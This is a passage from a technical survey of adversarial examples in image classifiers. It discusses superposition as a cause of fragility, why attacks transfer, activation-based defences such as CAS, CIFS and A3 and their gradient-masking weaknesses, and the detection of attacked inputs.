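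They measure superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. If a network with 20 hidden units stores all 100 features at length 1, this is 5. Before the ReLU, an input change $\delta$ moves the readouts by $W^\top W \delta$. The matrix $W^\top W$ has at most 20 non-zero eigenvalues, and they add up to 100, so the largest is at least 5, the number of features per dimension. Some perturbation therefore moves the readouts, taken together, at least five times as far in $\ell_2$ distance as it moves the input, even though no single readout gains that much.

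Gorton and Lewis trained networks at 30 sparsity levels and attacked them with one $\ell_2$ gradient step, using a budget of 10% of the average input size. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the network stored features in opposite pairs. The dip probably occurs because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to combine.

In a test of the reverse direction, adversarial training at the same sparsity levels reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks examined, the average overlap was about twice as high in the normal network as in the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

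Changing the sparsity also changes the data, which makes the first result harder to interpret. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the comparison against their hypothesis, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attack to pass through. The adversarially trained networks provide a partial check, because their superposition changed while the data stayed the same.

### Sparse autoencoders on image networks

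Nobody knows the full list of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure of how many features a network packs in. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet against $\ell_2$ attacks of different sizes, then trained sparse autoencoders on the networks' activations. An autoencoder limited to a few features per input should reconstruct the activations less accurately when the network packs in more features. The autoencoders had lower error on more robust networks.

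This shows that robust training affects autoencoder error, but it doesn't show that superposition makes image classifiers fragile. Gorton and Lewis say they have no other hypothesis for the lower error, but correlated channels could also explain it. If the channels of a robust network rise and fall together more, a few dictionary features can reconstruct them well, whether or not the network stores fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis also had no way to change superposition in a real network and see whether its robustness changed.

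The autoencoders also showed that a clean image activated 126 dictionary features on average in the last stage of the network, while a PGD image activated 351. This is a count per image, so pooling many images can't explain the increase, as it could for the flatter channel profiles of Bai and colleagues. However, FGSM images activated only 128. If attacks cause errors by spreading activation over many features, successful FGSM attacks should do this too.

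Attacked images also differ from the images an autoencoder is trained on, so the extra active features may partly result from the autoencoder fitting attacked images poorly. Stevinson and colleagues checked for a related problem in a CLIP vision transformer by replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. On images that had all fooled the network, accuracy rose to only 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested, and to 11% at the last. The reconstruction therefore keeps most of what makes the attack work. At the last layer it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%, so results from that layer should be treated with more caution.

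### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues tried to predict the attack itself. In their synthetic task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. This lets them recompute the right answer after any perturbation and count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the right answer. Their linear network compresses the input into a few dimensions with weights $W_e$, then computes each class's logit using a row of weights $w_c$.

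An attack from class $y$ to class $t$ has to raise $z_t - z_y$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes this difference by $(w_t - w_y) \cdot W_e \delta$, so the best direction under an $\ell_2$ budget is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_y).$$

The attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with $w_t - w_y$, including classes other than $y$ and $t$. For example, if three classes in two dimensions have directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, an attack from class 1 to class 2 does not change the evidence for class 3, because its overlaps with the other two cancel. If the third direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the same attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or 2.

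The attacks that PGD found closely matched the predicted direction. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the logit difference. The match would be just as close if no features overlapped.

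The experiments that varied the compression are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. With more classes per dimension, robust accuracy fell steeply:

| Size of the compressed layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
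| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Compression is clearly enough to create adversarial examples in this task, but removing it might not eliminate them in others. No image classifier is always right, whereas an uncompressed linear network can compute the right answer to this task exactly, so any change that alters its output also alters the right answer.

### Why attacks transfer

Attacks made for one network often fool another, and both explanations account for this. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile features. To test this, they trained five architectures on perturbed, relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's attacks fit the same trend, since they hardly transfer and other networks learn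 almost nothing from them.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether an attack transfers between two networks depends on whether they arrange their features in the same way. They varied how often the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of classes occurred together, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

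This result helps slightly to distinguish the two explanations. All these networks had to use the same evidence to solve the same task, but attacks rarely transferred between networks that shared features unless the arrangement also matched. However, the data determined whether the arrangements matched, so in practice both explanations predict more transfer between networks trained on similar data.

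The toy result also suggests a test on real networks. When Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers from scratch on CIFAR-10, the networks arranged the ten classes similarly each time, with cats near dogs, for example. When the researchers instead started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100% and the arrangement varied at random. If the arrangement determines how well attacks transfer, they should transfer less well between the pretrained networks than between those trained from scratch.

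### Widening the bottleneck in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the logits of a 12-layer vision transformer to control superposition in image classifiers. They then compared two profiles for each successful attack. The first is how much the pixel perturbation pushes each class's logit, based on the gradients at the clean image. The second is how much each class's weights overlap with the direction from the original class to the wrong one. They left those two classes out of the comparison because the attack affects them by design.

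The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between the weights of two classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | Overlap | Correlation between profiles | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

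When classes overlap a lot, the overlaps predict which other classes an attack will affect. The correlation also fell with width in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33. Poor accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain the trend, because clean accuracy stayed above 94% throughout. Geometry may explain part of the fall. In two dimensions, any movement that favours the wrong class over the right one points roughly along the predicted direction, whereas in ten dimensions it can deviate in many more ways.

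The last column is a bigger problem for the superposition account. Widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths and nearly eliminated the correlation, yet the network remained almost as easy to fool. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, it still classified 20% correctly under attack at the narrowest setting and only 15% at the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue from these figures that the vulnerability isn't a side effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. The figures also show that reducing superposition in the last layer did not make the network robust.

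Superposition could still contribute to the vulnerability, because features may overlap in the eleven or so layers before that, which the experiment did not control. If they do, we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the vulnerability comes from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and that it may be a secondary cause in some networks.

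They found a similar pattern without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerability. However, the correlation describes the shape of successful attacks, and the previous table shows that it can change a lot while robust accuracy barely changes.

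### Do the two explanations compete?

Faint signals and overlapping features can each produce adversarial examples without the other. In the example with one strong and one faint signal, a network with two dimensions can store both without overlap, but the faint one is still easy to reverse. In the example with 100 overlapping features, a change of 0.05 may be harmless to each feature separately, but together the changes move the target by 0.55. Adversarial examples for Nakkiran's black and white images seem to need neither cause, since the only pattern to learn is a very robust one.

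Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain the relabelling experiment, because attacks contain combinations of features that are useful on clean data. This explanation requires attacks to change features that are relevant to the target class. If an attack triggered "dog" only through unrelated features, a new network would learn to associate those features with dogs, which wouldn't help it recognise real dogs. In the 100-feature example, the best $\ell_2$ attack changes the target feature ten times as much as any other, so a new network could learn from that change. The fragile-feature account explains the result more directly.

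Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to connect the two by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so it has fewer features to store and less superposition. Elimadi used the same toy network, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and called the weak ones non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 at all four sparsity levels tested, while a normally trained network dropped none at two of these levels.

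The set-up almost guarantees this outcome. The weak features are 30 times smaller, so they contribute about 900 times less to the squared error, and dropping them barely increases it. The attack budget is a tenth of the average input size. At a sparsity of 0.9, that is about 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The features are also non-robust only in the sense of being small. The network reconstructs its input and has no labels to predict, so the experiment can't include the weak but highly predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues focus on. In a separate experiment with 100 equally strong features, adversarial training also made the network drop more features, which suggests that this training can reduce superposition even when no group of features is more fragile than the rest.

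### Are networks with more separable features more robust?

If overlap makes networks fragile, keeping features separate should help. A related idea is monosemanticity, where each unit responds to a single concept. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary ResNet-18 features with two more monosemantic kinds, one obtained by forbidding negative outputs during training and the other by passing the trained network's features through a sparse autoencoder. They then trained a linear classifier on each of the three.

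With correct training labels, the ordinary, autoencoder and non-negative features did about equally well on a 100-class version of ImageNet. When 90% of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with the ordinary features, 45.9% with the autoencoder features and 48.1% with the non-negative features. The monosemantic features also did better on test images with random noise, and their advantage grew as the noise increased.

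None of these tests used adversarial attacks, and random noise is a poor substitute for them. In the 100-feature example, overlap multiplied the effect of noise by about 1.4 and the effect of a coordinated $\ell_\infty$ attack by 11. A network could handle noise well and still fail under PGD, as Pu and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network did.

The direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Toy networks with less overlap are more robust. Stevinson and colleagues also kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. But in their vision transformers, separating the classes much better barely improved accuracy under attack.

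Zhang and colleagues' non-negative training may help fill the gap that Gorton and Lewis describe, because it changes how separate the features are in a real network without changing the data. Running AutoAttack on networks trained with and without it, at equal clean accuracy, would be a fairly easy way to test whether separating the features makes an image classifier harder to fool.

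## Training networks to keep their activations stable

Adversarial training already steadies a network's activations as a side effect, as the sensitivity ratios for VGG-16 showed. Several groups have tried to steady them further by targeting activations directly during training. Some add a loss term that grows when an attack changes certain units. Others insert a small module that scales channels up or down, and train it with the network. Most of these methods raise accuracy under PGD, but they raise it much less under AutoAttack and sometimes lower it.

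### A penalty on the most sensitive units

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced neuron sensitivity, first tried reducing the outputs of the most sensitive 10% of units in a normally trained VGG-16 by multiplying them by a constant. At 0.95, the network resisted attacks slightly better, but at about 0.7, its accuracy on clean images collapsed. Reducing the outputs of the same number of less sensitive units did far less harm. Because the network depends on its sensitive units, the next idea was to keep their activations stable.

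The resulting method, sensitive neuron stabilising, starts from a normally trained network. It attacks the training images with PGD, ranks the units in each layer by sensitivity and keeps the top 10% of layer $l$ as a set $\Omega_l$. It then retrains the later layers to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{l} \sum_{k \in \Omega_l} \frac{1}{HW}\, \big\| f_k(x) - f_k(x') \big\|_1,$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial training loss, $x'$ is the attacked copy of $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the last six of the 13 convolutional layers, with $\lambda = 5$, and froze the others. The table shows accuracy with different choices of units, under ten steps of PGD at 8/255.

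| Units in the penalty | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| Random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| Most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |
| Most sensitive 10%, ranked again after every epoch | 85.8% | 39.4% |

The gain is about two points, with no loss of clean accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 11.4% to 13.0%. The choice of units seems to matter, since penalising random ones left the network worse than plain adversarial training did. The comparison with penalising all units is harder to interpret, because the sum then has ten times as many terms and the same $\lambda$ gives a stronger penalty.

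Ranking by sensitivity can also pick the wrong units. In the earlier four-channel example, the most sensitive channel accounted for less than a fifth of the change in the logit gap, so penalizing only that channel would leave out the channels responsible for most of the change.

The penalty can also shrink without any change in the function the network computes. For example, it halves if a ReLU layer halves its activations and the next layer doubles its weights. The sharp fall in sensitivity that Zhang and colleagues found in the layers they retrained is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The sensitivity ratio would be a better check, because it divides each change by the size of the clean activation. They also found gains against two attacks that only query the network, but they did not test with AutoAttack.

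### Noise shaped like the attack

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) start from the same differences between clean and attacked activations, but train the later layers to cope with these differences rather than trying to shrink them.

They recorded how an attack changed the activations at the second convolutional layer of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes. From these changes they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how much each unit's change varies and which units change together. They then added random noise with this covariance to the layer, froze the weights up to that point, and retrained the remaining layers on clean images.

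The correlations between units made a large difference. Under AutoPGD, the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack, accuracy at a budget of 0.16 was 33% with the full covariance, 8% when each unit had its own noise level but no correlations, and 4% when every unit had the same noise level. The total amount of noise was equal in all three cases. Without noise, the network's accuracy was zero.

However, the covariance didn't have to come from attacked images. One computed from images with random pixel noise worked about as well, slightly worse at a budget of 0.04 (69% against 72%) and better at 0.18 (33% against 25%). Ordinary adversarial training did better than either, with 74% under PGD at a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for the shaped noise. Stronger noise also lowered accuracy on clean images. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, motivated by the variability of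 neurons in the brain.

### Channel-wise activation suppressing

Bai and colleagues built their method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), to quiet the rarely used channels that attacked images still activate after adversarial training. A CAS module averages each channel over its map and passes the averages to an auxiliary classifier, a single layer of weights $M$ that predicts the class by itself. The weight $M_{k,c}$ serves as a measure of how important channel $k$ is to class $c$. The module multiplies the channel's whole map by this weight,

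$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c}\, f_k,$$

and sends the result to the next layer. During training, $c$ is the right class. At test time the right class is unknown, so the module uses whichever class the auxiliary classifier predicts.

With $S$ modules in the network, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} L_{\text{CE}}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'), y\big),$$

where $p$ is the network's final prediction, $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the prediction of auxiliary classifier $s$, and $\beta$ sets how much the auxiliary classifiers count. PGD generates the training attacks against this same combined loss.

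The module reinforces whatever the auxiliary classifier predicts, so an attacker only has to fool that classifier. Suppose the auxiliary classifier in the four-channel example has the same weights as the last layer, which are 1 on channel 1 for the right class, and 3 and 4 on channels 3 and 4 for the wrong class. On the clean image it predicts the right class, and the module removes everything except channel 1. On the attacked image it computes 1.6 for the right class and 1.7 for the wrong one. The module then removes channel 1 and multiplies channels 3 and 4 by their weights, which increases the wrong class's lead from 0.1 to 5.9.

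Bai and colleagues reported large gains. They combined CAS with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that minimises the loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the predictions on clean and attacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results at the end of training were:

| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with CAS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52.8% | 56.0% |
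| Margin attack | 50.9% | 67.2% |
| NAttack (queries only) | 49.3% | 79.4% |
| AutoAttack | 47.5% | 48.4% |

The margin attack also uses PGD steps, but it tries to close the gap between the right class's logit and the largest other logit. NAttack has a similar goal. Bai and colleagues say the gains under these two attacks are large because CAS widens the gap between classes, and they take the AutoAttack result as confirmation that the improvement is real. But the gain was 0.9 points under AutoAttack, compared with 16 under the margin attack. At the best checkpoint during training, the gain under AutoAttack was only 0.1 points, from 48.3% to 48.4%.

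### Attacking the auxiliary classifier

Bai and colleagues let their attacks use the combined loss and also attacked the auxiliary classifier separately. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, repeated the test with an attacker who could choose how much weight to put on the auxiliary classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 with CAS in two places and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. Plain adversarial training scored 44.7% in this test. The last column shows their method, CIFS.

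| What the attack targets | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.2% | 49.9% |
| Final output and auxiliary classifiers, equal weight | 56.0% | 48.7% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 46.6% | 48.8% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| Second auxiliary classifier only | 87.7% | 50.0% |

The first row is a clear case of gradient masking. The CAS network scored 86.7% on clean images, so this attack raised its accuracy. This is probably because the module picks a column of weights based on the predicted class. That choice is held constant when computing the gradient of the final output, so the gradient contains no information about how to change the choice. Attacking the first auxiliary classifier avoids this problem and lowers the network's accuracy to 43.2%, below that of plain adversarial training.

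The margin attack was even more sensitive to the attacker's choice of weights. CAS scored 88.5% when the attack targeted only the final output, 62.3% with equal weights, and 44.2% when the attack targeted only the first auxiliary classifier. A figure like the 67% that Bai and colleagues reported can therefore result from poorly chosen weights.

### Choosing channels for two classes at once

CIFS (channel-wise importance-based feature selection) keeps the auxiliary classifier but relies on it less. Yan and colleagues calculate how much a small increase in each channel would raise the sum of the auxiliary classifier's two largest logits. A softmax turns these values into multipliers, which scale channels that lower the sum close to zero.

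CIFS uses the top two logits because the right class is often second. Under a 20-step PGD attack, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the right class first for 46.6% of images but in the top two for 71.7%. When CIFS used only the top class, the network failed on every image on which the auxiliary classifier failed. With the top two, attacks aimed at the auxiliary classifiers cut those classifiers' accuracy to 48.7%, but the network's final answer was right for 55.0% of the images, so the later layers corrected some of the mistakes.

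CIFS reached 48.7% accuracy against its worst-case attacker under 100-step PGD, four percentage points more than plain adversarial training. It also raised accuracy on attacked images of cats, the weakest class, from 16.7% to 22.3%.

Most of the four-point gain seems to come from reducing overfitting. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network often peaks partway through training and then declines, because the network starts to fit the particular attacks on its training images. The ResNet-18 peaked at 49.5% and ended at 44.7% without CIFS, but with CIFS it peaked at 49.8% and stayed close to that. CIFS therefore raised the peak by only 0.3 points, and it lowered the peak of a larger WideResNet by two points. Adding CIFS to TRADES reduced accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%.

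### Repairing fragile features

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that a network should repair its fragile features rather than discard them. They cite Ilyas and colleagues' finding that these features carry real information about the class. CAS and CIFS, in contrast, both assume that the network is better off without its fragile channels.

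The module works in two stages. In the first, a small network scores the robustness of every position in every channel of the feature map $f$. The Gumbel-softmax turns these scores into a mask $m$ with values close to 0 or 1, while still letting gradients through. A hard cut-off would block the gradients and could cause gradient masking. The mask splits $f$ into a robust part $m f$ and a fragile part $(1-m) f$. During training, an auxiliary classifier has to predict the right class from the robust part and the highest-scoring wrong class from the fragile part.

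In the second stage, another small network $R$ computes a correction to the fragile part $f^-$:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\, R(f^-).$$

Training adjusts $R$ until the same auxiliary classifier predicts the right class from $\tilde f^-$. The module then adds the robust and repaired parts and passes the sum on.

Unlike CAS, this module doesn't use a predicted class to choose a mask at test time, so a wrong prediction by the auxiliary classifier can't directly reinforce itself. But the gains are modest. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) report in *Supplementary Materials* that, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the module raised accuracy under the worst of four attacks from 22.5% to 23.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 59.3% to 58.2%. Added to TRADES, it raised accuracy under attack by one point but lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

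### Amplification and attenuation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, published in June 2026, introduces A3, the newest of these modules. A3 rescales activations by either amplifying or attenuating them. The finished network uses attenuation, while amplification is used only during training, to provide a bad example to move away from.

The module first averages each of the $C$ channels over its map and multiplies the list of averages by a learned $C \times C$ matrix. A Gumbel-softmax turns the results into a mask with one value $m_c$, close to 0 or 1, for each channel. Let $a_c$ be the sum of the absolute activations in channel $c$. The module then compares the total over the masked channels (those with $m_c$ near 1) with the total over all channels:

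$$s_1 = \sum_c a_c, \qquad s_2 = \sum_c m_c\, a_c, \qquad f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}.$$

The scaling factor $f$ always lies between 0 and 1. It determines the multipliers for both modes:

| | Masked channels | Other channels |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | $1 - f$ | $f$ |
| Amplification | $1 + f$ | $2 - f$ |

If the total is 100 and the masked channels account for 20 of it, then $f = \ln 21 / \ln 101 = 0.66$. Attenuation multiplies the masked channels by 0.34 and the others by 0.66, so it shrinks all the channels, but the masked ones more. Amplification multiplies the masked channels by 1.66 and the others by 1.34. Without the logarithms, $f$ would be 0.2, and attenuation would shrink the masked channels less than the others.

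Two extra losses train the module. The ranking loss compares an attacked image in attenuation mode with its clean version in amplification mode:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(\text{CE}_{\text{att}}(x') - \text{CE}_{\text{amp}}(x),\; 0\big).$$

For example, if the network gives the right class a probability of 40% for the attacked image and 70% for the amplified clean one, the cross-entropies are 0.92 and 0.36, and the ranking loss is their difference, 0.56. Training can reduce this loss by improving the network's prediction on the attacked image or by worsening its prediction on the amplified one. Once the attacked image has the lower cross-entropy, the ranking loss is zero and has no further effect. Without this limit, training can worsen the amplified predictions too much. A version that kept only the reward for doing badly in amplification mode reduced clean accuracy to 11%.

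The second extra loss, a contrastive loss, pulls the logits for the attacked image toward those for the clean image in attenuation mode, and pushes them away from those in amplification mode. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the logits. The full training loss is the ordinary adversarial loss plus the ranking loss plus five times the contrastive loss.

### Results on CIFAR-10

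*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* also compares A3 with the earlier modules under the same conditions. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each module added to ordinary adversarial training.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | Margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
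| with CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 43.4% |
| with CIFS | 80.6% | 51.3% | 49.1% | 43.7% |
| with separation and recalibration | 82.8% | 51.5% | 49.2% | 45.9% |
| with A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

All four modules improve accuracy under PGD and the margin attack, but CAS and CIFS slightly reduce it under AutoAttack. They did so in all 18 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method compared. Bai and colleagues had found small gains for CAS under AutoAttack. Yan and colleagues, using a reduced version of AutoAttack, measured a loss of 1.3 points for CAS and a gain of 2.2 for CIFS at the end of training. Two independent tests therefore count against CAS, while the evidence on CIFS conflicts.

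A3 raised AutoAttack accuracy in all 18 combinations, by 0.9 to 4.3 points, and had the best score in 16. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The same paper's ablation helps explain the difference.

### Switching the A3 module off

The researchers trained a network with A3 and then tested it with the module in different modes, including switched off.

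| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 47.5% | 48.2% | 44.3% |
| Trained with A3, amplification | 84.2% | 50.4% | 47.8% | 50.7% | 45.9% |
| Trained with A3, masked channels removed | 85.0% | 51.0% | 48.3% | 51.2% | 46.6% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 46.7% |
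| Trained with A3, attenuation | 84.4% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 52.3% | 47.3% |

With the module off, the network still beats an ordinary adversarially trained network by 2.4 points under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, a gain that comes entirely from how it was trained. Switching attenuation on adds another 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack, or 56 of the 10,000 test images. About four fifths of the total AutoAttack gain therefore remains without rescaling at test time. The network beats the ordinary one even in amplification mode, which training is designed to make worse.

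The rescaling helps mainly against attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient, adding 8.1 points under 100 steps of PGD and 0.7 under the margin attack. This may be because the module's scaling factor depends on the image. An attack can raise the cross-entropy of a correctly classified image by shrinking all of its logits, which makes the network less confident but does not change its answer. PGD may waste part of its budget this way. AutoAttack's ratio-based loss avoids this because it stays the same when all the logits shrink by the same factor.

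Three other changes in the ablation show the same pattern. Using a plain ratio instead of logarithms, removing the limit at zero from the ranking loss, and using a hard cut-off for the mask each lowered PGD-20 accuracy by six to seven points but AutoAttack accuracy by less than half a point. If the researchers had tuned the design on AutoAttack instead of PGD, they would have had little reason to prefer the more complicated version.

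The paper checks for gradient masking. Accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps or has a larger budget, and the gradient-free Square Attack is weaker than the gradient attacks. These checks would detect gradients that carry no information, but they are less likely to detect usable gradients that point partly in a useless direction. The gap between PGD-100 and AutoAttack is a warning sign because it is 9.7 points for the network with A3, compared with 3.2 for the ordinary one. A simple further test would be to generate PGD images with the module off and classify them with it on.

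### Suppress or repair?

The A3 ablation also bears on Kim and colleagues' argument against discarding fragile features. Keeping only the masked channels reduced clean accuracy to 32%, while removing them left it at 85%, so the network can largely do without whatever useful information they hold. Under AutoAttack, removing them completely lowered accuracy by 0.7 points compared with turning them down.

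This comparison isn't fair, because the network was trained with attenuation and never adapted to losing the channels. Repair did beat suppression in the comparison of modules, where separation and recalibration scored 45.9% under AutoAttack, more than two points above CAS and CIFS. But the repair module also adds several layers to the network, and the extra capacity may account for some of the gain. FPCM, a module that adjusts the high- and low-frequency parts of the features without sorting the features into robust and fragile, scored 46.1% in the same comparison.

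A more convincing difference is how each module chooses which activations to suppress. CAS and CIFS rely on an auxiliary classifier's class prediction, which an attacker can target, and Kulkarni and Weng's defence had the same weakness. The other two modules learn a mask that does not depend directly on a predicted class, and they are the ones that improve on adversarial training under AutoAttack.

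### Where to insert the module

Most of these methods act near the output. Bai and colleagues explain that CAS works better there because an auxiliary classifier can't measure the importance of early channels well. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-20 was 40.3% with CAS after the second of the four blocks and 48.9% with CAS after the fourth, compared with 46.5% for plain adversarial training.

A3 also goes after the last block by default. Its results at other positions are less clear-cut:

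| Position of A3 in ResNet-18 | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| After block 1 | 85.3% | 52.1% | 47.0% |
| After block 2 | 84.6% | 51.2% | 46.1% |
| After block 3 | 79.1% | 51.1% | 44.8% |
| After block 4 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| After blocks 3 and 4 | 71.1% | 44.3% | 36.9% |

Under PGD-20, the last position for the module was clearly the best. Under AutoAttack, it beat the first by only 0.3 points, and the first had higher clean accuracy. In the larger WideResNet, the second of three blocks was marginally better than the last under AutoAttack. The preference for late layers may therefore reflect how the module interferes with PGD more than where robustness comes from. Preble and colleagues' shaped noise, by contrast, worked best in early layers.

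Adding a second module can raise or lower a network's accuracy under attack. CIFS reached 48.7% under PGD-100 with both of its modules, compared with 46.0% and 44.8% with each one alone. Adding a second A3 module lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by more than ten points.

### Costs and cheaper alternatives

In the 2026 comparison, clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points with A3, 2.3 with separation and recalibration, 2.6 with CAS and 4.4 with CIFS. These figures depend on the training set-up. Bai and colleagues found that CAS raised clean accuracy by more than two points, as did Yan and colleagues.

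These methods add little to the computation that adversarial training already requires. A3 adds 0.27 million weights to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18, nearly all of them in its $512 \times 512$ matrix, and increases the computation for each image by 0.4%. Separation and recalibration adds 1.26 million weights and 3.6% more computation. With CIFS, one pass through the training set took 172 seconds instead of 166. The figures for A3 leave out some of its training computation, because its extra losses require the clean version of every image as well as the attacked one. When each attack takes ten PGD steps, this should add roughly a tenth to the training time.

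Simpler changes to training can produce similar gains. Bai and colleagues' plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 46.6% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 41.9% at its last. Choosing when to stop training made a 4.7-point difference, more than A3's gain on this architecture. The 2026 baseline of 44.3% lies between the two scores, so overfitting may already have reduced its robustness. Comparing each method at its best checkpoint would show how much of A3's benefit remains.

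Changing the loss can also improve robustness. In the 2026 comparison, TRADES without any module scored 47.0% under AutoAttack, almost as high as adversarial training with A3. Adding A3 to TRADES raised the score to 49.3% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

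## Detecting attacked inputs from their activations

A defender can leave a network unchanged and try to refuse attacked inputs, instead of training the network to classify them correctly. A detector learns what the network's activations look like on ordinary inputs and scores each new input by how much its activations differ from those. It flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

If a developer sets the detection threshold at the 99th percentile of clean images' scores, 1% of clean images will cause false alarms. The detection rate is the share of attacked images that score above the threshold. Many papers report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms to be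 usable, so Carlini and Wagner (2017) recommend in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that papers report at least the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with 1% false alarms. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 95. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 ordinary inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

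$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

Catching every attack would barely change this figure, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. A detector with 1% false alarms may still be useful if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort, but an alarm alone would be a poor reason to lock someone out of an account.

### Distance from the class means

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assume that a layer's activations for each class form a cloud around the class average, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Their score is equivalent to the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest average:

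$$s(x) = \min_c\; (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

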